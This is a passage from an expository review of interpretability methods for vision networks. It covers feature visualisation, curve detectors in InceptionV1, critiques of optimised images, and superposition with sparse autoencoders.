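The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. It equals 1 when the tables have the same proportions. Maximising $C$ together with the activation therefore favours images that excite the unit in different ways.

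For one unit this produced several kinds of ball, but for another it produced cats, foxes and cars, so the method can provide evidence against a simple label as well as for one. It can also mislead, because making the images differ sometimes adds unrelated details such as eyes. The article therefore checks its guesses against photographs, and concludes that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". A few months later, Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) added that the 2017 work had not shown how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

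### Five lines of evidence on curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) picked a modest case in the hope of persuading sceptics. They studied ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. The network was trained to classify photographs, and nothing in that task rewarded detecting curves. Each unit seems to respond to curved lines and boundaries in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Researchers can easily draw artificial curves, and the units are close enough to the pixels that researchers can trace how the network computes each unit's response.

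**Optimised images.** Every search for an image that strongly activates one of these units produced curves, with or without the diversity term. This is good evidence that the units don't respond about equally to several unrelated things. Cammarata and colleagues point out that the search could still miss a weaker secondary response, because it looks only for the strongest one.

They therefore looked at photographs from across the full range of activations of unit 379, which is active in about 11 per cent of cases. The strongest activations came from curves that matched the optimised image, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Activations near zero (before the rectifier) came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

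Cammarata also labelled more than 800 of these images by hand without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Strong activations went almost entirely with curves, but strong activations are also very rare. To take this into account, the researchers estimated how much each category contributes to the unit's average output. For a category $c$, this share is

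$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{\int a\,p(a)\,P(c \mid a)\,da}{\int a\,p(a)\,da},$$

where $p(a)$ is how often activation $a$ occurs and $P(c \mid a)$ is the fraction of images at that activation with label $c$. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 images counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in 10.

Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit. To support this, they made pictures of the earlier units that had driven each response, which showed faint curves the labeller had missed. This would be a weak check on its own, because the method draws whatever the earlier units respond to, and some of those units also detect curves.

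Labels made by a second person without those pictures would have tested the explanation better. The researchers also found that most images labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all, which is partly why they don't report what proportion of curves it detects.

Photographs don't come labelled with a radius or an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves and varied both. Some simple drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and fill made little difference. They also drew angles made of two straight lines and gradually rounded them, to test whether the units respond to any shape with the right orientation. The peak response grew stronger as the shapes became rounder.

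The drawings also showed that the units respond partially to straight edges, and that barely visible changes in a curve can shift the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" therefore describes a strong tendency, with exceptions a viewer would not predict.

A tuning curve plots a unit's activation against one property of the stimulus, in this case orientation. The researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit and recorded the activations of all ten units. Each unit had a roughly bell-shaped response around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response fell, the next unit's rose. The ten units leave some gaps in coverage, and other units that respond to curves in two orientations help fill them.

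Neuroscientists had already used similar methods on an artificial network. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, they showed the network's units 362 shapes from earlier experiments on brain cells and found responses to shape like those of cells in V4, an area of the visual cortex.

Each unit in layer 3b receives input from earlier curve detectors through 5 × 5 grids of weights. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights from an earlier detector with a similar orientation form a curve, so the later unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the path of a longer one. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, and the whole pattern rotates with the later unit's preferred orientation.

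This calculation leaves out one rectifier between the layers, and Olah and colleagues don't know what many of the smaller weights do. But Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) understood the main pattern well enough to imitate it. In *Curve Circuits*, they set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and its units responded to synthetic curves much as the originals do.

### Why agreement is stronger than a clear picture

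Each of these methods can mislead, but they mostly do so for different reasons.

| Evidence | How it could mislead | Evidence less exposed to this |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | Show only the strongest response, under unnatural conditions | Photographs across all activations |
| Photographs | Curves come with other things, such as clock faces | Synthetic curves |
| Synthetic curves | Leave out shapes that nobody thought to draw | Photographs across all activations |
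| Rotated photographs | Rotate the background along with the curve | Synthetic curves |
| Weights | Depend on correct labels for earlier units | Measured responses of the later unit |

Suppose a unit does not detect curves, and each of three methods has a one in five chance of indicating that it does. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only one time in 125. The errors here are not fully independent, because the same group ran the tests with the same hypothesis in mind and relied partly on optimised images to label the earlier units.

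The methods agree on each unit's orientation, as well as on the fact that it detects curves. The orientation in the optimised image should match both the peak of the unit's tuning curve and the tilt of its weights. If viewers were only seeing a vague resemblance to curves, these orientations would not match across a whole family of units.

Much of this evidence is quantitative, including the tuning curves, the responses to synthetic shapes and the 55 per cent share. The weights are numbers too, although the researchers mostly judged their pattern by eye, as they did the optimised images. So the claim that these neurons detect curves doesn't rest on pictures alone. It is also unusually easy to test, since drawing a curve at a chosen angle takes much less work than producing controlled images of dogs' heads.

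Olah and colleagues found units they had not anticipated, which is some evidence against the worry that viewers might see only the concepts they already have. These units, which they call high-low frequency detectors, respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. The researchers found them confusing at first, but now think they help to find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background.

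### The defence of qualitative research

Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, defend the wider practice of learning from observations that nobody has yet quantified. Their main examples are cells and spectral lines. People discovered cells by looking through microscopes, and counting white blood cells became a medical tool only much later. Spectral lines became properly quantitative when Bohr connected them to the orbits of electrons. Olah and Jermyn think research on the inside of neural networks is at a similarly early stage, with even its basic concepts in dispute.

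Supporters of this view argue against measuring too early. A single number can help researchers choose between a few known hypotheses, but it gives little help when nobody knows which hypotheses to consider. A physicist in the 1800s who wanted to explain the Sun's energy would not have considered nuclear physics.

A precise metric may also track the wrong property. Olah and Jermyn give an example from their own group's work on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. Summary statistics made one change to the training look promising, and the researchers didn't realize the statistics were misleading until they inspected the features. The argument seems right, but it also applies to pictures, because a viewer's impression can track the wrong property and is harder for someone else to check.

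Olah and Jermyn admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work. As a safeguard, they propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern that cannot be an artefact of measurement or come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object under study. They compare this to an informal version of statistical significance. The pattern should be so complex that chance is not a serious explanation, even if the researcher picked the best example out of hundreds. Their examples include cells, the weights between curve detectors, and the pictures from DeepDream.

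### What the signal of structure can establish

DeepDream usually applies activation maximisation to a whole layer. It starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever the layer already responds to, for example by maximising the sum of the layer's squared activations. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each step makes it more birdlike. Olah and Jermyn say the resulting structure comes only from the network.

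This view is too strong for pictures that start from photographs, because the photograph influences what appears. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported that horizons tend to fill with towers, and leaves with birds and insects. They also started from random noise and described the result as purely the work of the network. But in the same post they wrote that optimising from noise works poorly unless one also requires the image to resemble natural images statistically, for instance by having correlated neighbouring pixels. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that hand-designed constraints of this kind may introduce outside biases.

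A narrower version of the argument still holds. A rule that neighbouring pixels should be similar contains no information about animals or buildings. A network trained mostly on animals produced animals, and one trained on places produced architectural scenes from noise. The difference must come largely from the networks. This reasoning would not work for a generator trained on photographs, because such a generator already contains information about what objects look like.

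Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that saliency maps fail the test for a related reason. Some methods produce striking maps whose structure comes mostly from the input photograph. Such a map may still show something about the network, but its detail is not evidence that it does, so researchers need another argument or an experiment.

A pattern can also pass the test even when the human label for it is wrong. *Zoom In* contains a good historical parallel in Theodor Schwann, who was right in 1839 that living things are built from cells but badly wrong that cells form in much the same way as crystals.

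Cammarata and colleagues found the same problem in layer 4a of InceptionV1. One unit appeared to detect upward-facing curves, but its responses at two other angles were confusing. In photographs, it seemed to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The unit's responses had structure under either description, and the researchers conceded that choosing between "curve" and "cup" was partly a matter of judgement.

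The test also provides little evidence about how common such units are. It allows cherry-picking, so a striking example shows only that at least one such structure exists. Showing that a typical unit is understandable requires a random sample, and the long experience that Olah and colleagues cite does not replace one.

### From ten curve units to one continuous structure

Later work has mostly supported the finding about curves, but has changed the view of which parts of a network detect them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) repeated the tuning test on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, using SAE features instead of single neurons. In the second layer, it found features that each respond to curves at a specific angle and together cover all angles. This supports the idea that different network designs learn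 similar curve detectors, for which *Zoom In* had only anecdotal evidence.

The same study sampled neurons and SAE features at random and had people rate how interpretable they were without knowing which was which. In every layer, both the authors and 16 non-experts rated the features as more interpretable than the neurons. The study also gives a reason to be careful with labels, since one feature that looked like a corner detector responded only when the corner was well aligned with the grid of patches.

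Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, revised the earlier account more directly in *Structuring Sparsity*. They re-examined InceptionV1 with a method that finds small groups of directions, rather than the single directions an ordinary SAE finds. They concluded that the curve detectors all read from one continuous structure, which they call a curve manifold.

A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose a layer stores a curve's orientation $\theta$ as the two numbers $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. As the curve turns, this pair moves around a circle. A unit with preferred orientation $\theta_i$ can combine the two numbers into

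$$\cos\theta_i\cos\theta + \sin\theta_i\sin\theta = \cos(\theta - \theta_i).$$

If the unit then subtracts 0.5 and applies a rectifier, it is active only for curves within 60 degrees of its preferred orientation. Ten such units, evenly spaced, would produce overlapping responses much like the ones Cammarata and colleagues measured in 2020. The real structure is more complicated, and Fel and colleagues report additional components that vary faster with the angle.

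On this account, the early researchers were right that the network represents curves and their orientations, but the ten units measure a single quantity rather than representing ten separate concepts. Fel and colleagues hypothesise that activations are sums of a few such structures. Their method assumes low-dimensional groups, so finding them does not independently prove that the network is organised this way. Their comparison on DINOv3 is better evidence, because grouped directions described the activations more compactly than single directions did.

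## The view that a unit's preferred image does not explain its behaviour

Cammarata and colleagues tested their claim about curve detectors by showing the units curves drawn at chosen angles. If the units had not responded, the label would have been wrong. Other labels rest on pictures alone, and some researchers object to those on principle. They argue that the picture that activates a unit most, however clear, is a poor guide to how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

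### Intuitions and hypotheses

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on the inside of networks relies too much on intuition and too little on falsifiable claims, those that some possible result would refute. Their two case studies are saliency maps and work on single neurons.

The dog-face channel of Yosinski and colleagues also responded to flowers. Someone who likes the label "dog-face detector" can reply that the flowers look a bit like a face, or that the label never meant that the channel responds to nothing else. Unless someone has stated in advance how the channel should respond to flowers, its response to them cannot refute the label. The flowers could refute a more specific hypothesis, such as "Every dog's face activates this channel more than any picture without a dog."

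Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep their intuitions but turn them into clear hypotheses and test them. They worry that viewers assume too much from pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, quote three of these assumptions: that the picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a clearly separate part of the task, and that the network as a whole behaves as the neuron does. Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether optimised images are representative.

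### Comparing activations layer by layer

If an optimised image for the class "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the network's intermediate layers as those photographs do. For example, units that respond to paws in photographs should respond to the paws in the optimised image. If the image gets a high cat score through quite different units, we learn little from it about how the network recognises real cats.

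Geirhos and colleagues checked this on an unaltered Inception-V1, the network with the curve detectors. They used the last layer, which has one unit for each class, because they knew what each of those units was supposed to detect. They picked ten classes at random and made ten optimised images for each, using Olah and colleagues' method. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. Comparing all 1,000 classes in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they also compared only a sample of the possible pairs.

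For each pair of images, they took the full list of activations in a layer and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order from lowest to highest, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They averaged this over pairs of photographs from the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), pairs from different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs made up of a photograph and an optimised image for its class ($r_{\text{opt}}$). Then they rescaled the result:

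$$s = \frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The score is 1 if the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, if photographs of the class had a correlation of 0.30 with each other and 0.20 with photographs of something else, an optimised image with a correlation of 0.22 with the class would score 0.2.

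The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a photograph of a cat was about as different from the optimised cat as from a photograph of a pizza. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

The low scores matter because they continue into the middle of the network, where a good picture of a cat should activate the units that photographs of cats activate in common. Low scores in only the first few layers would not matter much, because optimised images have odd colours and textures, and units that detect edges and textures should respond differently to them.

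The rise in similarity towards the end is less reassuring than it looks. Raising the activation of a unit in the last layer more or less requires the search to make activations in the layers just before that one resemble those for the class. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that similar activations in late layers may have arisen along different paths.

### What a low score can mean

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their results support a slightly narrower conclusion, because two images that score 0 can still have something in common. Photographs of a cat and a pizza share general features of photographs, such as smooth surfaces and blurred backgrounds, and an optimised image lacks much of this. It could therefore activate many of the units that matter for cats and still score near 0, because the missing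 general features lower its score. The check shows that the network processes the image as a whole very differently from a photograph of a cat, but it can't show that the image has none of the features the network uses to recognise cats.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper raised the related concern that the images might fail only because they are unlike the training data. In response, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the similarities between photographs using two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as the original data but is somewhat harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only things outside those classes. Photographs of the same class in either collection still resembled each other more than optimised images resembled the original photographs, except in the last few layers.

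An ordinary change of dataset is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though both collections contain only photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that optimised images may be much further from the training data than even NINCO is. But if the network processes optimised images as something quite foreign, that is a reason to doubt that they show how it processes photographs.

Even a picture that passes the check could be a poor explanation. Geirhos and colleagues imagine training data in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass could pass, but a viewer would mistake the unit for a cow detector. Top images pass automatically because they are photographs, but they would mislead the viewer in the same way.

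### What the highest and lowest points of a function reveal

The similarity check covers one network and one way of making pictures. Geirhos and colleagues also asked, more generally, what we can predict about a unit's response to other images if we know only which images activate it most and least.

They treat the unit as a function $f$ that takes an image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer gets the image with the lowest activation, the image with the highest, and both activations. This is more than viewers usually get, because researchers often show only the image for the maximum, and their search may have found only a local maximum. The viewer then has to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

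A viewer who always guesses the value halfway between the lowest and highest activation will never be wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that for many kinds of function, including neural networks, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error.

A unit with a single input between 0 and 1 is enough to see why. Take

$$f_1(x) = 0.02x + 1.96\max(0,\, x - 0.5), \qquad f_2(x) = 1.98x - 1.96\max(0,\, x - 0.5).$$

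Each is a tiny neural network with one rectifier. Both rise steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so their lowest and highest points are identical. But at $x = 0.5$, $f_1$ is 0.01 and $f_2$ is 0.99. A viewer who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both, and whatever it is, it will be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. It doesn't even help to know that both functions always increase. (The proof in the paper uses functions with flat stretches, which brings the error up to the full half.)

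If these were units in an image network, $f_2$ would respond strongly to any image halfway similar to its optimised image, while $f_1$ would need a near-perfect match. The optimised image shows where a unit's response peaks, but not how wide the peak is.

Two linear units can also have the same preferred image but behave differently. Suppose an image has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, each ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and compare the units $0.9a + 0.1b$ and $0.1a + 0.9b$. The optimised image is plain white for both, with a value of 1, and both have their minimum of 0 when the image is all black. But the first unit depends almost entirely on $a$ and the second on $b$, so for the image $(1, 0)$ the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

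Geirhos and colleagues use a different pair, $a$ and $1 - b$. Both can have their minimum at $(0, 1)$ and their maximum at $(1, 0)$, but their values at $(1, 1)$ are 1 and 0. They also state in their proof that the viewer can recover a linear unit exactly if its minimum lies at $(0, 0)$. The pair with weights 0.9 and 0.1 is a counterexample, since its maximum lies at $(1, 1)$. They therefore slightly understate the problem for linear units.

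The following table gives the results of Geirhos and colleagues for different kinds of knowledge about the unit.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the viewer predict its activation, at least roughly? | Can the viewer tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network with the lowest possible average error on some data | No | No |
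| Its activation changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs grow | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is linear, with more than one input | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Here, "No" means that for nearly every function of that kind, there is another function of the same kind with the same two images and the same two activations for which the viewer's method fails. (Linear functions have more exceptions.) The viewer can still be right about many units. There can also be some progress even where the answer is "No". For convex functions, for example, Geirhos and colleagues prove only that the error can be as large as a quarter of the range, instead of half.

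A limit $L$ on how fast the activation can change is more useful. In the example with one input, a viewer who knows that $L = 1.5$ can conclude that the activation at 0.5 is between 0.25 and 0.75, because it can differ by at most 0.75 from the known value at either end. With $L = 1$, the only possible function is the straight line. But assuming a small limit for real units would be optimistic, because barely visible changes to a curve can shift a curve detector's activation by several standard deviations.

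### How much the theorem rules out

The two linear units have the same picture only because the theorem lets every pixel vary freely between 0 and 1. Erhan and colleagues instead limit the length of the image, which makes a linear unit's picture its weights, up to scale. With length 1, the two images are about $(0.99, 0.11)$ and $(0.11, 0.99)$, which are easy to tell apart. Multiplying each image by the unit's activation, 0.906, gives the exact weights.

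Geirhos and colleagues concede this in a remark, though they add that inputs always have bounds in practice. That is true, but a researcher who measures pixel values from mid-grey can choose a length small enough to keep the image within those bounds. Limiting the image's length is therefore a good reply to the theorem for linear units. It doesn't work for $f_1$ and $f_2$, because with one input a limit on length is just another interval, and two functions can share their extremes on it and still differ in the middle. This second problem also applies to units beyond the first layer, which are generally not linear in the pixels.

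One can also object that the theorem is about guarantees, so a method fails if even a single function defeats it, including one that training would almost never produce. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple and that training could easily produce them, but they leave open how often it does.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a particular unit's label is wrong. It is also consistent with the finding that people can predict activations from optimised images better than chance, since their reading of the pictures may happen to work for the units they saw. But no one can tell from the picture alone whether that reading works for a given unit.

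If the theory is a useful guide to real units, units that are closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 for which an earlier study had measured human interpretability. They ran activation maximisation from each unit's top images and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps, because a linear unit's gradient would not change direction at all.

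Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps of the search were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which seems right since only the first measure showed a relationship.

### Other evidence, and units in the middle of the network

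Supporters of feature visualisation can also say that they never relied on it alone. This is probably their best reply, because some of their other evidence supplies the information that the theorem shows feature visualisation lacks. For instance, a tuning curve would distinguish a unit like $f_1$ from one like $f_2$.

The reply is weaker if the additional evidence is just more preferred images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently near them. This applies to top images as much as to optimised ones. It helps more to measure the unit's response to inputs it doesn't prefer, as Cammarata and colleagues did with photographs from the whole range of activations.

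The similarity check is also limited because it used units in the last layer, while most of the interesting claims are about units in the middle of a network. Curve detectors are much closer to the pixels, so there are fewer layers in which the network could process an optimised curve and a photographed curve differently. Their pictures might do quite well on a similar check, but results for the last layer can't show whether they would. One could test this by comparing a unit's optimised images with photographs that activate it strongly, using photographs that activate it weakly as the baseline.

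The last layer should have been a favourable case in one respect, because the researchers knew what each of its units stood for and training had rewarded each unit for responding to that.

### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about one, and suggest always combining it with other methods, such as images from the dataset. In the conference summary of *Don't trust your eyes*, they describe its best use as generating hypotheses. They also warn outside auditors against relying on optimised images, because whoever controls a network can alter these images while barely changing how the network behaves on photographs.

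On this view, the pictures of Le and colleagues' face neuron were a good reason to suspect that it detected faces, and measuring its accuracy on labelled photographs tested whether it did.

Olah and Jermyn would accept much of this advice, but they count a sufficiently complex pattern as strong evidence in itself. Geirhos and colleagues' results are compatible with that, since an optimised image can reflect real structure that photographs rarely activate. But such structure doesn't explain how the network handles photographs, which is usually what people want to know.

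Researchers continue to find new uses for optimised images. *SALVE* (2025), for example, applies activation maximisation to SAE features instead of single neurons, with penalties for large pixel values and for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It describes the resulting image as "revealing the visual pattern it has learned to detect". The theorem applies here too, because an SAE feature is also a function of the image, and knowing which image maximises it does not determine most of its values on other images.

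### Keeping optimised images close to photographs

Geirhos and colleagues asked anyone who proposes a new kind of feature visualisation to run their check on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so. Its method starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and looks for an image $x$ that maximises

$$f(x) - \lambda\,\| h(x) - h(x_0) \|,$$

where $f$ is the activation of the chosen unit and $h$ is the full list of activations in an earlier layer. The second term penalises the image if the network processes it differently from the original photograph. (The method also applies the same random crops and noise to both images at every step.)

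Ordinary optimised images again did badly on the check. The accentuated photographs did so well that they resembled photographs of the class more than those photographs resembled each other. This is possible because a typical example, with the features of its class exaggerated, can be closer to all the members of the class than they are to one another.

The method partly guarantees this result, however, because the search starts from a photograph and the penalty keeps some of the compared activations close to those of that photograph. Without the penalty, the images drifted towards ordinary feature visualisations. A very strong penalty gave excellent similarity in early layers but lower similarity in later ones. The similarity is therefore not entirely automatic, but it is much weaker evidence than it would be if the method weren't designed to produce it.

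*Feature Accentuation* also includes a potentially misleading image, made by accentuating the class "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana. This was one of the classes whose scores the photograph suppressed most. The search changed the photograph substantially, so a viewer might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. To prevent this, the paper adds a saliency map that hides the parts of the image that didn't originally contribute to the unit's activation.

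*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) moves further away from activation maximisation. It starts with reference photographs, such as random photographs of a class or image patches that strongly activate a hidden unit. It then searches for an image whose activations in a few layers have the same distribution, channel by channel, as those of the references. The method sorts both sets of activations and matches them by rank. If a channel has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for the new image and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 for the reference, the search pushes 0.2 towards 0.1, 0.4 towards 0.3, and 0.9 towards 0.5. This matching ignores where in the image the values occur, but it discourages patterns that repeat far more often than in a photograph.

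A comparison of VITAL, a newer method, with older ones shows another weakness of ordinary optimised images. Each method made pictures for the classes of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, and the same network then classified them. With the method of Olah and colleagues, the network assigned only 21.3 per cent of the pictures to the intended class, even though the search had tried to raise that class's score. Presumably the pictures raised the scores of other classes even more. With VITAL, the figure was 99.9 per cent. CLIP, a separate network, recognised the intended class in 6.7 per cent of the older method's pictures, 66.6 per cent of VITAL's and 69.1 per cent of real photographs.

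These are large improvements, but a method that imitates photographs can bring back features that merely appear alongside what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues had hoped to avoid such features by optimising images. If a unit responds to a bird's beak and most of the reference photographs contain grass, matching their activations favours grass as well.

To address this for units in the middle of a network, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit under study, so that grass should count for little. The picture then depends on the quality of that estimate as well as on the choice of photographs. *Feature Accentuation* acknowledges a similar conflict. An image may have to depart from the original photograph to reveal that a unit relies on something it shouldn't, but the penalty discourages such departures.

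## The view that concepts lie in directions rather than in single neurons

Geirhos and colleagues argue that a picture of a unit can show little about what the unit does. A third group of researchers think that the unit is often the wrong thing to picture. They think networks do represent abstractions, but store each one as a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units. This view overlaps with the defence of pictures, because Olah and colleagues had already defined features as directions in 2020 and treated the single neuron as a common and convenient case.

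### Top images for random directions

For an image $x$, the activations of all the units in a layer form a list $\phi(x)$. A direction $v$ is a list of weights of the same length, and the image's value along it is $\phi(x) \cdot v$. If a layer has two units with activations 5 and 10, the image's value along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ is $3 + 8 = 11$. A single unit is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

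In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single units, and then did the same for directions with random weights. They used AlexNet and a small convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, and tested both on images outside their training data. The top images for random directions looked as coherent as those for units. For example, one random direction produced a row of 2s, which the researchers described as sharing a loop at the lower left. They concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units" carries the meaning.

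This undercuts the usual reason for calling a unit a detector. If an arbitrary mixture of units also has coherent top images, such images can't show that a particular unit is special. Labeling a direction from its top images has the same problem.

A likely explanation is that the network places similar images close together. If the activations form tight clusters, one for each style of digit, the images with the highest values along any direction will come from the cluster furthest out in that direction, so they will resemble each other. Their resemblance is evidence that the network groups similar images, but not that the direction itself has a meaning.

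The evidence for this view is fairly thin. Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, showed only a few rows of them, and did not look at weaker activations. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites later work that compared units with human labels and found that units matched concepts more closely than random directions did.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also gives a theoretical reason to expect single units to differ from other directions in some layers. If a layer's activations go straight into another linear calculation, rotating them and undoing the rotation in the next weights leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so single units have no special status. A rectifier on each unit breaks this symmetry, because rotating before a rectifier gives a different result from rotating after it. Convolutional layers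 usually have such rectifiers, but the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer does not, so there is less reason to expect its individual entries to be meaningful.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Even where units have a special status, many are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues give the example of unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Images optimised for the unit show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. The researchers conclude that the unit responds to several unrelated things rather than to a subtle property they share.

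Units with several meanings make a network much harder to analyse. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

Training can produce a polysemantic unit simply because such a unit reduces the error. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) imagine a network with one unit that can only be on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each with its own correct answer. If the unit turns on only for A, the network gets A right and has to guess among three answers the rest of the time. Its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the unit turns on for both A and B, it is harder to interpret, but the network always guesses between two answers, and the error falls to $\ln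 2 \approx 0.69$.

### Three features in two dimensions

The more influential explanation is superposition: a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Three features in a layer with two units are enough to show how this works. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.87).$$

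The network stores a set of features by adding up their directions. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applying a rectifier. When only feature 1 is present, the activations are $(1, 0)$ and the three dot products are $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. The two values of $-0.5$ are interference, caused by the overlap between directions. The rectifier turns them into 0, so the network recovers all three features exactly.

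When two features are present at once, the network recovers them inaccurately. Features 1 and 2 together give $(0.5,\, 0.87)$, which reads back as $0.5$, $0.5$ and $0$, so the network recovers each of them at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the network recovers none of them.

Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present in 1 per cent of images, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 3 images in 10,000, and the average squared error is about 0.00015. Giving features 1 and 2 a unit each and ignoring feature 3 would produce an average squared error of 0.01. But if each feature is present in half of all images, the error is 0.56 with superposition and 0.5 when feature 3 is ignored.

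In this example, pictures of single units would also miss feature 3. The first unit is most active for feature 1 and the second for feature 2. Feature 3 lowers the activity of both, so when features appear one at a time, it is never in either unit's top images, even though the network stores all three equally well.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements. They trained one to store five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as directions forming a pentagon. Without the rectifier, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. Large layers can hold many more features, because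 the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so the effect in small networks is well established. Elhage and colleagues were much less sure about real networks, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize".

It is also hard to define a feature. "Cat plus car" is a direction too, and it's hard to say why it should count for less than "cat" without appealing to human taste. "Toy Models of Superposition" settles on defining a feature as a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably set aside a neuron, and admits that this is slightly circular. So the theory that concepts lie in directions still relies on single neurons, in a larger network, to define a feature.

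### How a sparse autoencoder looks for directions

If a layer holds features in superposition, someone has to find their directions. An SAE looks for them by writing the layer's activations, here called $x$, as a sum of a few directions:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x - b) + c\big).$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, $z_i$ is the activation of that SAE feature, and $b$ and $c$ are constants that the SAE learns along with $W$. There are usually more features than the layer has units. Training minimises

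$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} z_i .$$

The sum is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the problem has no unique answer. In the triangle example, the three directions add up to zero, so the activations $(1, 0)$ equal $d_1$, but also $2d_1 + d_2 + d_3$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

The penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. An SAE with features along the horizontal and vertical axes could also reconstruct feature 2, but it would need two active features, and their total activation would be $0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37$ instead of 1. Training therefore favours the original three directions if the features rarely occur together.

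This objective does not give features names. Researchers usually name a feature by looking for what its top images (or top texts, for a language model) have in common, so the original question about neurons also applies to features. An SAE feature deserves more attention than a random direction because it helps describe the activations concisely. But coherent top images are no better evidence for its label than for a neuron's.

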